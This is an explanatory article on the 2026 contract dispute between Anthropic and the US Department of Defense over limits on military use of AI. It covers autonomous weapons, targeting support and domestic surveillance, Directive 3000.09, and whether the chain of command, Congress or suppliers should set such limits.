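# AI in military operations: the debate over safeguards, oversight and ethical limits, and over who should set them

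## What is being decided, and how the question arose in 2026

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in drone and satellite footage, plan operations, search surveillance data and steer weapons. Much of this software does one narrow job. Since 2024 the United States government has also used large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for military and intelligence work. A single model can summarise an intercepted call, write code and draft a plan of attack, so a rule about its use affects many kinds of work.

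People who argue about military AI disagree about what the limits on its use should be and about who has the authority to set them. The usual candidates for that authority are the military chain of command, the legislature, the companies that build the models, and states acting together. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, though the two are easy to conflate. For example, an officer can believe that no language model should choose whom to kill and still deny that a software company may write that rule into a government contract. A shareholder who thinks the rule is foolish can still defend the company's right to decide what it sells.

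In 2026, a contract dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, brought both questions to public attention. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, so quotations and court papers use that name.) Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the two positions at the start of her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic held that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The department held that it, rather than a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

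These positions don't contradict each other, since Anthropic's claim was about limits and the department's was about authority. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that officials argued existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. If they were right, the dispute was almost entirely about who decides. Anthropic thought they were wrong, at least about surveillance, so some disagreement about the limits remained.

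### The four contested uses

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy is an old example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal, and then it dives onto the source. People choose the area and the type of target but do not approve the particular radar it attacks.

Two phrases describe how much a person does between activation and impact. With a human in the loop, the software may find a tank and line up the shot, but a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the system begins attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Navies can run close-in guns this way because an incoming missile leaves little time to approve each burst. Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself, since an operator in the loop can approve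 without really looking and one on the loop may have two seconds to object. Both are supposed to secure "human control", a broader term for a person's informed and effective say over a use of force.

The wording matters because Anthropic objected only to "fully autonomous" weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive defined these as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection and engagement of targets. He called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. A naval gun with a supervisor on the loop is autonomous on the usual definition but arguably not fully autonomous on his, so two people who both say they oppose autonomous weapons can disagree about that gun.

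AI targeting support is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a human who decides whether to attack. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis and weapons targeting platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven included prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, published in The Straits Times. Court filings of June 2026 disclosed that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, also ran inside Maven during the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with supporting the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one target roughly every three minutes. That rate doesn't show how long a person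 spent on each target, since many people can check targets in parallel, but it does make the number and training of those people important.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons does not cover targeting support, because a human makes the final decision. Targeting support may well be the military use of AI with the largest consequences at present. Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, points to Gaza, Ukraine and Iran as wars in which such systems are already in use. She argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither policy nor law has properly addressed the harm to civilians that may follow.

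Domestic surveillance raises a different problem, because the people at risk are the country's own citizens and the government may hold their data lawfully. For example, Amodei wrote that under current law the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to read them all, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's life, and can do so for millions of people. Anthropic's limit covers only domestic surveillance. Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement with the department prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

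Nuclear command is the system of sensors, communications and people through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and orders a launch. The standard example, which predates modern AI, is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. AI could be used in such a system to read the sensors, draft the options or, in the extreme case, send the order. The 2026 dispute involved nuclear command only marginally. Officials confirmed that Anthropic and the department had an exchange about intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to the AFP report in Malay Mail, *Pentagon warns Anthropic* (2026). CBS News reported that commanders later had to remove Anthropic's products from various systems, including those for nuclear weapons, but this does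 not show that the products had a role in launch decisions.

Three principles of the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, bear on every decision to attack, whatever software helped to make it:

- Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
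- Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The fullest treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States has not ratified it, but the department's law-of-war manual accepts all three principles. These rules do not cover domestic surveillance in peacetime, which the US constitution and statutes limit instead. This is partly why a phrase such as "lawful use" refers to different legal limits in different settings.

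### Who holds authority in the United States

No single American institution decides how the military may use AI. Congress makes the law, provides the money and sets defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The president commands the armed forces. The Department of Defense issues its own directives, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which is internal policy, not statute. Courts rule only on cases brought before them. Suppliers can decline a contract, and they can limit how their models are used through contract terms, through a general usage policy, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. The source of a limit affects how long it lasts and whom it binds. A contract term binds the department until the contract ends, a directive binds officers until the department's leaders change it, and a statute binds both the department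 and the president until Congress amends it or a court strikes it down.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on the premise that AI development should put safety first, and the company later sought military work. Amodei says it was the first company to deploy a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, on the government's classified networks. The department used Claude there for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In the summer of 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to an Associated Press report in Financial Express, *US defense chief warns Anthropic to let military use AI*. Rosen notes that the administration accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions when it awarded the contract.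 The department later asked for new terms.

The change came on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed the AI strategy published as Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any purpose the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully do what people intend. In a speech that month at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, he said he would shrug off models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

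A report about Venezuela then made the contract talks much worse. US forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro in a raid in early January, and on 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Two sources told Axios the same, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny it, and a spokesperson said only that any use of Claude had to comply with the company's policies (Christou, 2026, *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says*).

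Officials were angry because Anthropic had reportedly asked, after the raid, whether its software had played a part in it. A senior administration official told Axios that the question caused alarm across the department because it implied that Anthropic "might not approve if it was". Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had never raised objections to particular military operations. Both statements can be true, since a company can ask about an operation without objecting to it. The suggestion that Anthropic might disapprove rests on one unnamed official's reading of its question. But whatever Anthropic meant, a commander who expects a supplier to review an operation afterwards may wonder whether the supplier will support the next one.

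On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday the 27th to grant the military unrestricted use of Claude. The Associated Press's source called the discussion cordial, but Mint's *Hegseth sets Friday deadline for Anthropic to drop AI safeguards*, which relayed reporting by Axios, described it as tense. Officials threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and from contractors' work on them. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to put national security needs first.

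Officials gave their reasons anonymously that week. One told AFP, "Legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user," and said the department had only ever given lawful orders. Another acknowledged the department's dependence on Claude, telling Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now".

On Thursday 26 February, a day before the deadline, Amodei refused to remove two exceptions to the military's use of Anthropic's models, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He based only the second objection on the limits of today's technology. He allowed that such weapons might one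 day prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. He added that, to the company's knowledge, neither exception had so far held back the armed forces' use of its models.

Amodei also called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The point has some force, though a military planner could reply that an essential supplier that might refuse is itself a security risk. That reply would justify finding a second supplier, but it is much less obvious that it would justify a designation the government had previously used against foreign companies such as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

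On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those already relying on it. Hegseth announced the same day that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was unmistakably "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* reported that Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department wanted to use AI without having to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones.

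Michael's example fits Anthropic's limit poorly, because a defence against drones with a human supervising it isn't obviously a weapon that takes people out of the loop entirely. But it shows what the department disliked about any such limit. Somebody has to decide whether a given system falls inside the exception, and if the exception is in a contract, the supplier has a say in how to read it. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) insisted in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had never believed a private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". He was claiming authority over categories of use, while Hegseth feared that it would turn into authority over operations. Emails between Amodei and Michael, which a court released in the summer, support this reading. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real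 fight* (Constantin, 2026) concludes from them that the two men were fighting over guardrails and not over access.

The president's order also affected civilian agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, dropped Anthropic from its procurement schedule, and the State Department began removing Anthropic's products. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff it was disabling Claude, which it had rolled out to all of them only in December, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

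News reports and court papers date the designation anywhere from 27 February to 5 March, because the government made it in stages and under two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates the government's actions to 27 February and 3 March. Anthropic received a letter on 4 March, and Reuters reported the formal designation on 5 March. In its brief to a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that one determination dated 3 March did not arrive until 19 March. It also distinguished the two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code. By all accounts, no American company had received such a designation before.

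The scope of the designation was also disputed. Hegseth had announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have cut Anthropic off from much of American industry. Amodei read the letter of 4 March as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to customers other than the department.

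In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Only she could grant exemptions, for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative. Hegseth had objected over who gives the orders, accusing the company of seeking a veto. Davies instead cited security, warning that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in the department's daily operations.

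On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation in two lawsuits, alleging that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for protected speech. It filed one in the federal district court in northern California and the other, a petition, in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the second of the two statutes (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

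The department had begun lining up other suppliers before the deadline passed. In the week of the ultimatum, officials confirmed that xAI's Grok was cleared for classified use and that OpenAI and Google were close to clearance. OpenAI announced an agreement late on 27 February, within hours of the president's order. It accepted the department's clause on lawful purposes and reportedly negotiated some safeguards, though Rosen points out that the contract is not public. By the autumn the department had signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

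Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth had planned. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after he set the six-month deadline, and the military kept using Claude in that war. The deadline passed in late August. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to replacing Claude in its classified work. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave the same statement to a trade publication, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

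The BBC had asked because several people familiar with the matter, among them former officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, attributed the delay to how deeply Claude had been built into Maven, saying such tools are "not just plug and play".

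## The case for leaving the limits to the military chain of command

Claude proved hard to remove from the department's systems, and that kind of dependence is much of what worries Hegseth, Michael and their supporters. They usually accept that safeguards, oversight and ethics are proper subjects of debate, but deny that a company selling the software may settle them through its terms of sale. They seldom argue that military AI needs no limits, and their position is compatible with considerable caution about the technology. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report.

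### The reasons for military authority

The argument starts from civilian command. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces through a secretary of defense. If a war goes badly or a strike kills civilians, voters can punish the president's party, and Congress can question the secretary or withhold money. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, traces public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission.

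This reasoning applies whether or not one agrees with Anthropic's limits. Someone who does can imagine a different supplier, one with large business interests in China, whose contract forbids using its model to defend Taiwan. Most people would want an elected government to decide whether the model could be used for that purpose.

Supporters argue that commanders should have the authority to set the limits because they bear the responsibility, and can go to prison for what they order. American service members must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and a court-martial can try an officer for giving one or carrying one out. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, despite his defence that he had followed orders. A software executive risks nothing comparable when a strike goes wrong. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy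 Is Up For Debate*, a department official placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

Criminal liability is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it mostly punishes people who meant to do wrong or didn't care. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military found that the crew had not known it was a hospital, disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. Errors made with AI are likely to resemble the mistake at Kunduz more than the deliberate killing of civilians at My Lai. Early in the Iran war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

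The argument from reliability is that people could die if soldiers were relying on a model during an operation and it stopped working as they expected. A supplier might cut off access to the model or alter it, or the model might decline a request because its maker trained it to. The June memorandum therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which missions depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

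Michael applied this argument to Anthropic when he testified to senators on 19 May. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, he said the company's question about the Maduro raid had given officials "the sense that this was not a reliable partner". He added that Anthropic's written terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons, all uses the department wanted to move into. This doesn't contradict Amodei's claim that his two exceptions had not yet held back the armed forces, because Michael was talking about future uses.

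Reliability is a strong reason to object to a supplier that can switch off a model in the middle of a mission, but a weaker reason to object to a limit that everyone knew about when they signed. A commander can plan around a missile's known range and use another missile for longer shots. Similarly, the department could require suppliers to give up any means of interference and still accept a short list of excluded uses. Supporters of military control can reply that a general-purpose model has no such clear boundary, so arguments about what an exclusion covers will arise when there is least time to settle them, as in Michael's example of a swarm of enemy drones.

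The administration seems willing to accept some written limits. The Cipher Brief described news reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had overruled the designation of Anthropic for its contract with the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence. The revised contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on data about American citizens.

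Supporters also argue that threats change faster than laws. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said on 30 September, in a speech reported in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that anyone who writes a policy on AI will find it outdated six months later. A law that fixes the permitted level of autonomy might leave American forces waiting for Congress to vote while an adversary fields something new.

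Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 turned the arguments from reliability and speed into a contract term, "any lawful use". If military AI is a race, as he had argued, a negotiated list of permitted uses slows the military down, because the two sides must reopen it whenever somebody finds a new use. "Any lawful use" avoids that and gives operators one standard. Without it, an officer whose software draws on models from four companies might have to know four usage policies. Michael told the senators that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the terms after their lawyers reviewed them, which he took as a sign that the terms were reasonable. Their acceptance is some evidence that companies can tolerate the clause, though firms competing for defence contracts have reason to sign terms they dislike. The clause also shifts most of the dispute to what counts as lawful, and the Associated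 Press described Hegseth's demand as covering any use that the Pentagon *deemed* lawful.

The argument from civilian command is a good reason to deny a company the authority to set limits, but it is weaker against Congress, whose members are also elected. The case against a statute therefore depends almost entirely on speed, and the department's record there is mixed. It issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and didn't replace it until 2023, whereas Congress passes a defence authorization act every year. A secretary can act overnight in an emergency and Congress can't, but for routine updates the difference is smaller than supporters suggest.

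### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, is the main limit the chain of command has set for itself in this area. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It sets requirements for design, testing and training, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

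The directive's central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. It covers weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator" and sets out how to get them approved. The text therefore doesn't support the statement, by the official who spoke to NOTUS, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

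A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The software may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the missile at the end of its flight. A weapon that works only in this way needs no senior review under the directive. There are three other exemptions:

- Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment.
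- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive doesn't cover some technology, including mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out most AI targeting support. Maven can propose hundreds of targets, but it doesn't fire anything. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

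All other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the undersecretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, at the first stage and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

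### A radar-hunting drone in the review

Suppose the Air Force wants a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy, and officials have to decide whether it is autonomous. If an operator picks out one known radar and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. If the operator tells it to attack any radar of a certain model within a certain area, nobody has selected a specific target. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. By the same reasoning, a model of radar doesn't either, so the drone is autonomous and needs the senior review. Adding a mode in which an operator picks each radar wouldn't exempt it, because the review also covers weapons with both kinds of mode.

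The drone fits none of the exemptions. Its target, a radar, is equipment, but the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence, and this drone searches for things to attack. It also carries an explosive. The Air Force therefore sends its request to the undersecretary for policy.

Before development, the three officials check the design. The drone must finish its search within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions. The design must account for the risk to anything that isn't a target, such as a civilian air-traffic radar with a similar signal or a school beside an air-defence radar. The officials also look for protection against hacking, a preliminary legal review and plans to test the drone against realistic enemy tactics, such as switching radars off or setting up decoys.

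The second review takes place once the Air Force has built and tested the drone, and it examines results rather than plans. The tests must have assessed the drone's reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching functions off, and lawyers must have completed a full legal review. If the officials refuse approval, the Air Force cannot field the drone. If they approve it and the Air Force later adds a camera and software for hunting lorries, the change in targets is probably large enough to require both reviews again.

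The directive's goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials do not have to show that the drone will never hit the wrong thing. The reviewers don't examine individual attacks. A commander decides whether to launch, under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the terms of the approval. With this drone, people exercise judgment mostly when they choose the area, the period and the type of radar, perhaps an hour before the drone finds one.

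### The revision ordered in 2026

Michael's May testimony also started, or at least announced, the present revision. Senator Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, asked him about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems. The department had requested about $55 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225 million the year before. Ernst said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate", and asked whether anyone had reviewed the rules.

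Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing what adversaries could now do and what the United States had learned in Iran. He wanted drones that search for mines on their own in the Strait of Hormuz, and space-based interceptors that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He said that policy would have to distinguish levels of risk and change more often. His examples support distinguishing levels of risk better than a general loosening, because both involve machines finding or attacking other machines, and the present directive forbids neither. An interceptor might need review by senior officials because it falls outside the narrow exemptions for local defence, but they could approve it.

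In a memorandum on 5 June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated directive and required annual reviews after that, the first fixed schedule in the policy's history. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

Outsiders have had little chance to influence the revision. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what considerations were going into it, and had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter a week later. He feared that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Among specialists, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. Horowitz is fairly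 unconcerned, telling NOTUS that his team wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

Other policies around the directive have changed. In April the department revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions (in the loop) to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon. It acknowledges "serious moral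 and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Ten days may well be enough for a familiar jammer or interceptor, and the department says the memo does not change the rules on operational use. Even so, a secretary can use a memo like this to change the conditions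 under which reviewers work without revising the directive.

Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's drone efforts under one four-star officer. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command but must notify Congress within 60 days, that the Senate must confirm its commander, and that the budget and acquisition powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. An internal memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the memo as saying that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This suggests that the department intends to go as far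 as it can without a new law, though "available" presumably limits the secretary to powers he already has.

### Can the chain of command check itself?

A secretary can replace the directive. The department can also bypass the review without changing the directive, because any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirement in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. Presidential policy is no more durable. The June memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's equivalent and its associated guidance in a single sentence. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

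Defenders reply that this flexibility is the purpose of the arrangement, since a rule written for today's drones could stop a ship's crew from defending itself against newer ones. They can add, with Horowitz, that the military has its own reasons to be careful, because an unreliable weapon wastes munitions and may kill the people using it. Those are good reasons to expect testing, but they offer less protection against a weapon that works perfectly on a list of targets drawn too broadly. They have almost no bearing on the surveillance of Americans, where critics worry about systems that work well. The directive doesn't govern that surveillance.

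The vagueness of "appropriate" has a similar defence. A gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town, so no single definition would suit both. The directive also makes the word somewhat more specific by setting requirements on time, area, training and the ability to switch functions off. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that even the Senate committee's bill to write the review process into law keeps the phrase, though it adds detail. But it is hard to name a weapon that the phrase would clearly forbid. Officials who wanted to approve a system could nearly always decide that choosing an area and a type of target involved enough judgment.

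The officials who review proposals for autonomous weapons therefore need to be independent, but they have little independence. The undersecretaries are political appointees who work for the secretary, and the working group that advises them includes only government employees and serving personnel. One of the undersecretaries, Michael, also leads the department's research and engineering and argues for more autonomous weapons. The reviewers can still reject a proposal, but they would be refusing something their superior wants.

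Supporters point to people with more protection. The law bars department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' senior military lawyers. An inspector general can investigate waste and misconduct, and reports to both Congress and the secretary. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 also requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days. These are real checks, but the administration has removed people who carry out the first two. In early 2025 Trump dismissed the department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, and Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The notification rule is harder to evade, although Congress may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

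It is also hard to find out whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the seven years since the first directive. The services may have avoided proposing weapons that would need review, in which case the rule worked as a deterrent, or they may have categorized their weapons to fit the exemptions. The 2023 revision was meant to make the process easier to follow, and Breaking Defense reported that it added a flow chart and a working group but no major new limits. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

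Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of approved weapons would help an enemy prepare for them, and officials can brief members of Congress in private instead. But the argument from civilian command assumes that voters and their representatives can learn enough to hold somebody responsible. That argument is harder to make when the department has chosen not to publish a targeting doctrine that is unclassified.

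## The case for limits written by Congress

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the case for Congress in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), a week before the government broke with Anthropic. He objected less to either side's terms than to a defense secretary and a chief executive negotiating them at all. The public has no say in such a deal, and it may not survive a change of secretary, chief executive or supplier.

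He thought both sides had a point. A company may choose its customers, so Anthropic had no duty to sell without conditions. But the military has to control its own tools, and nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell it an F-35 and then decide which missions the aircraft could fly. In principle, Anthropic can keep its limits and the department can buy from someone else.

Rozenshtein imagined a different administration in 2029 that wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Readers who sided with Anthropic against Hegseth would probably want that president to be free to drop the company. He also doubted that Anthropic's two limits were obviously right, since autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations and intelligence agencies may need AI to search public information for real threats. Reasonable people disagree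 about such questions, and in his view Congress exists to settle them.

His practical argument was that a supplier's refusal can't constrain the government because it will get the same capability from another company. OpenAI's quick agreement with the department largely confirmed this. Suppliers can still win some limits, as Anthropic reportedly did with the National Security Agency, but each limit covers one company's product under one contract. A statute could cover every model the department buys or builds, and Rozenshtein suggested it could also specify what companies must or must not build into the systems they sell.

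Congress has funded military AI for years with few conditions. That is weak evidence of a democratic decision to leave the matter to the department, because members rarely vote on military AI separately from the rest of an enormous defence bill.

### The constitutional division of war powers

Article I of the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise armies and maintain a navy, and to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". The Treasury can pay out nothing unless Congress appropriates it, and Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The objection to a statutory limit on AI starts with Article II, which makes the president commander in chief. If choosing how to fight is part of command, Congress can decide whether to buy a weapon but perhaps not how a commander uses it. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote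 that Congress's war powers do not extend to laws that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

Lawyers usually approach such conflicts through *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. If Congress has said nothing, he is in a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power to act depends on the circumstances. If he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

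At present the president is in one of the two stronger positions. Congress has funded the department's AI programmes, which amounts to some authorization, but has said little about how much a machine may decide. If Congress banned autonomous weapons that lack human supervision and a president ordered troops to use one anyway, his power would be at its lowest ebb, and he would have to argue that the choice of weapons belongs to him alone. The text of Article I counts against him, as does Jackson's remark that Congress's power to regulate the forces "may to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions". In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court also held a naval captain liable for seizing a ship on presidential orders that went beyond what Congress had authorized.

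A general rule about a class of weapons looks much like other regulation of the armed forces, but a rule about how a commander must confirm each target in the middle of a campaign comes closer to Chase's line. The president's claim is probably strongest when he is repelling a sudden attack. Most of the 2026 bills allow for weapons that intercept incoming missiles, which makes military sense and also keeps the bills away from a dispute over that power.

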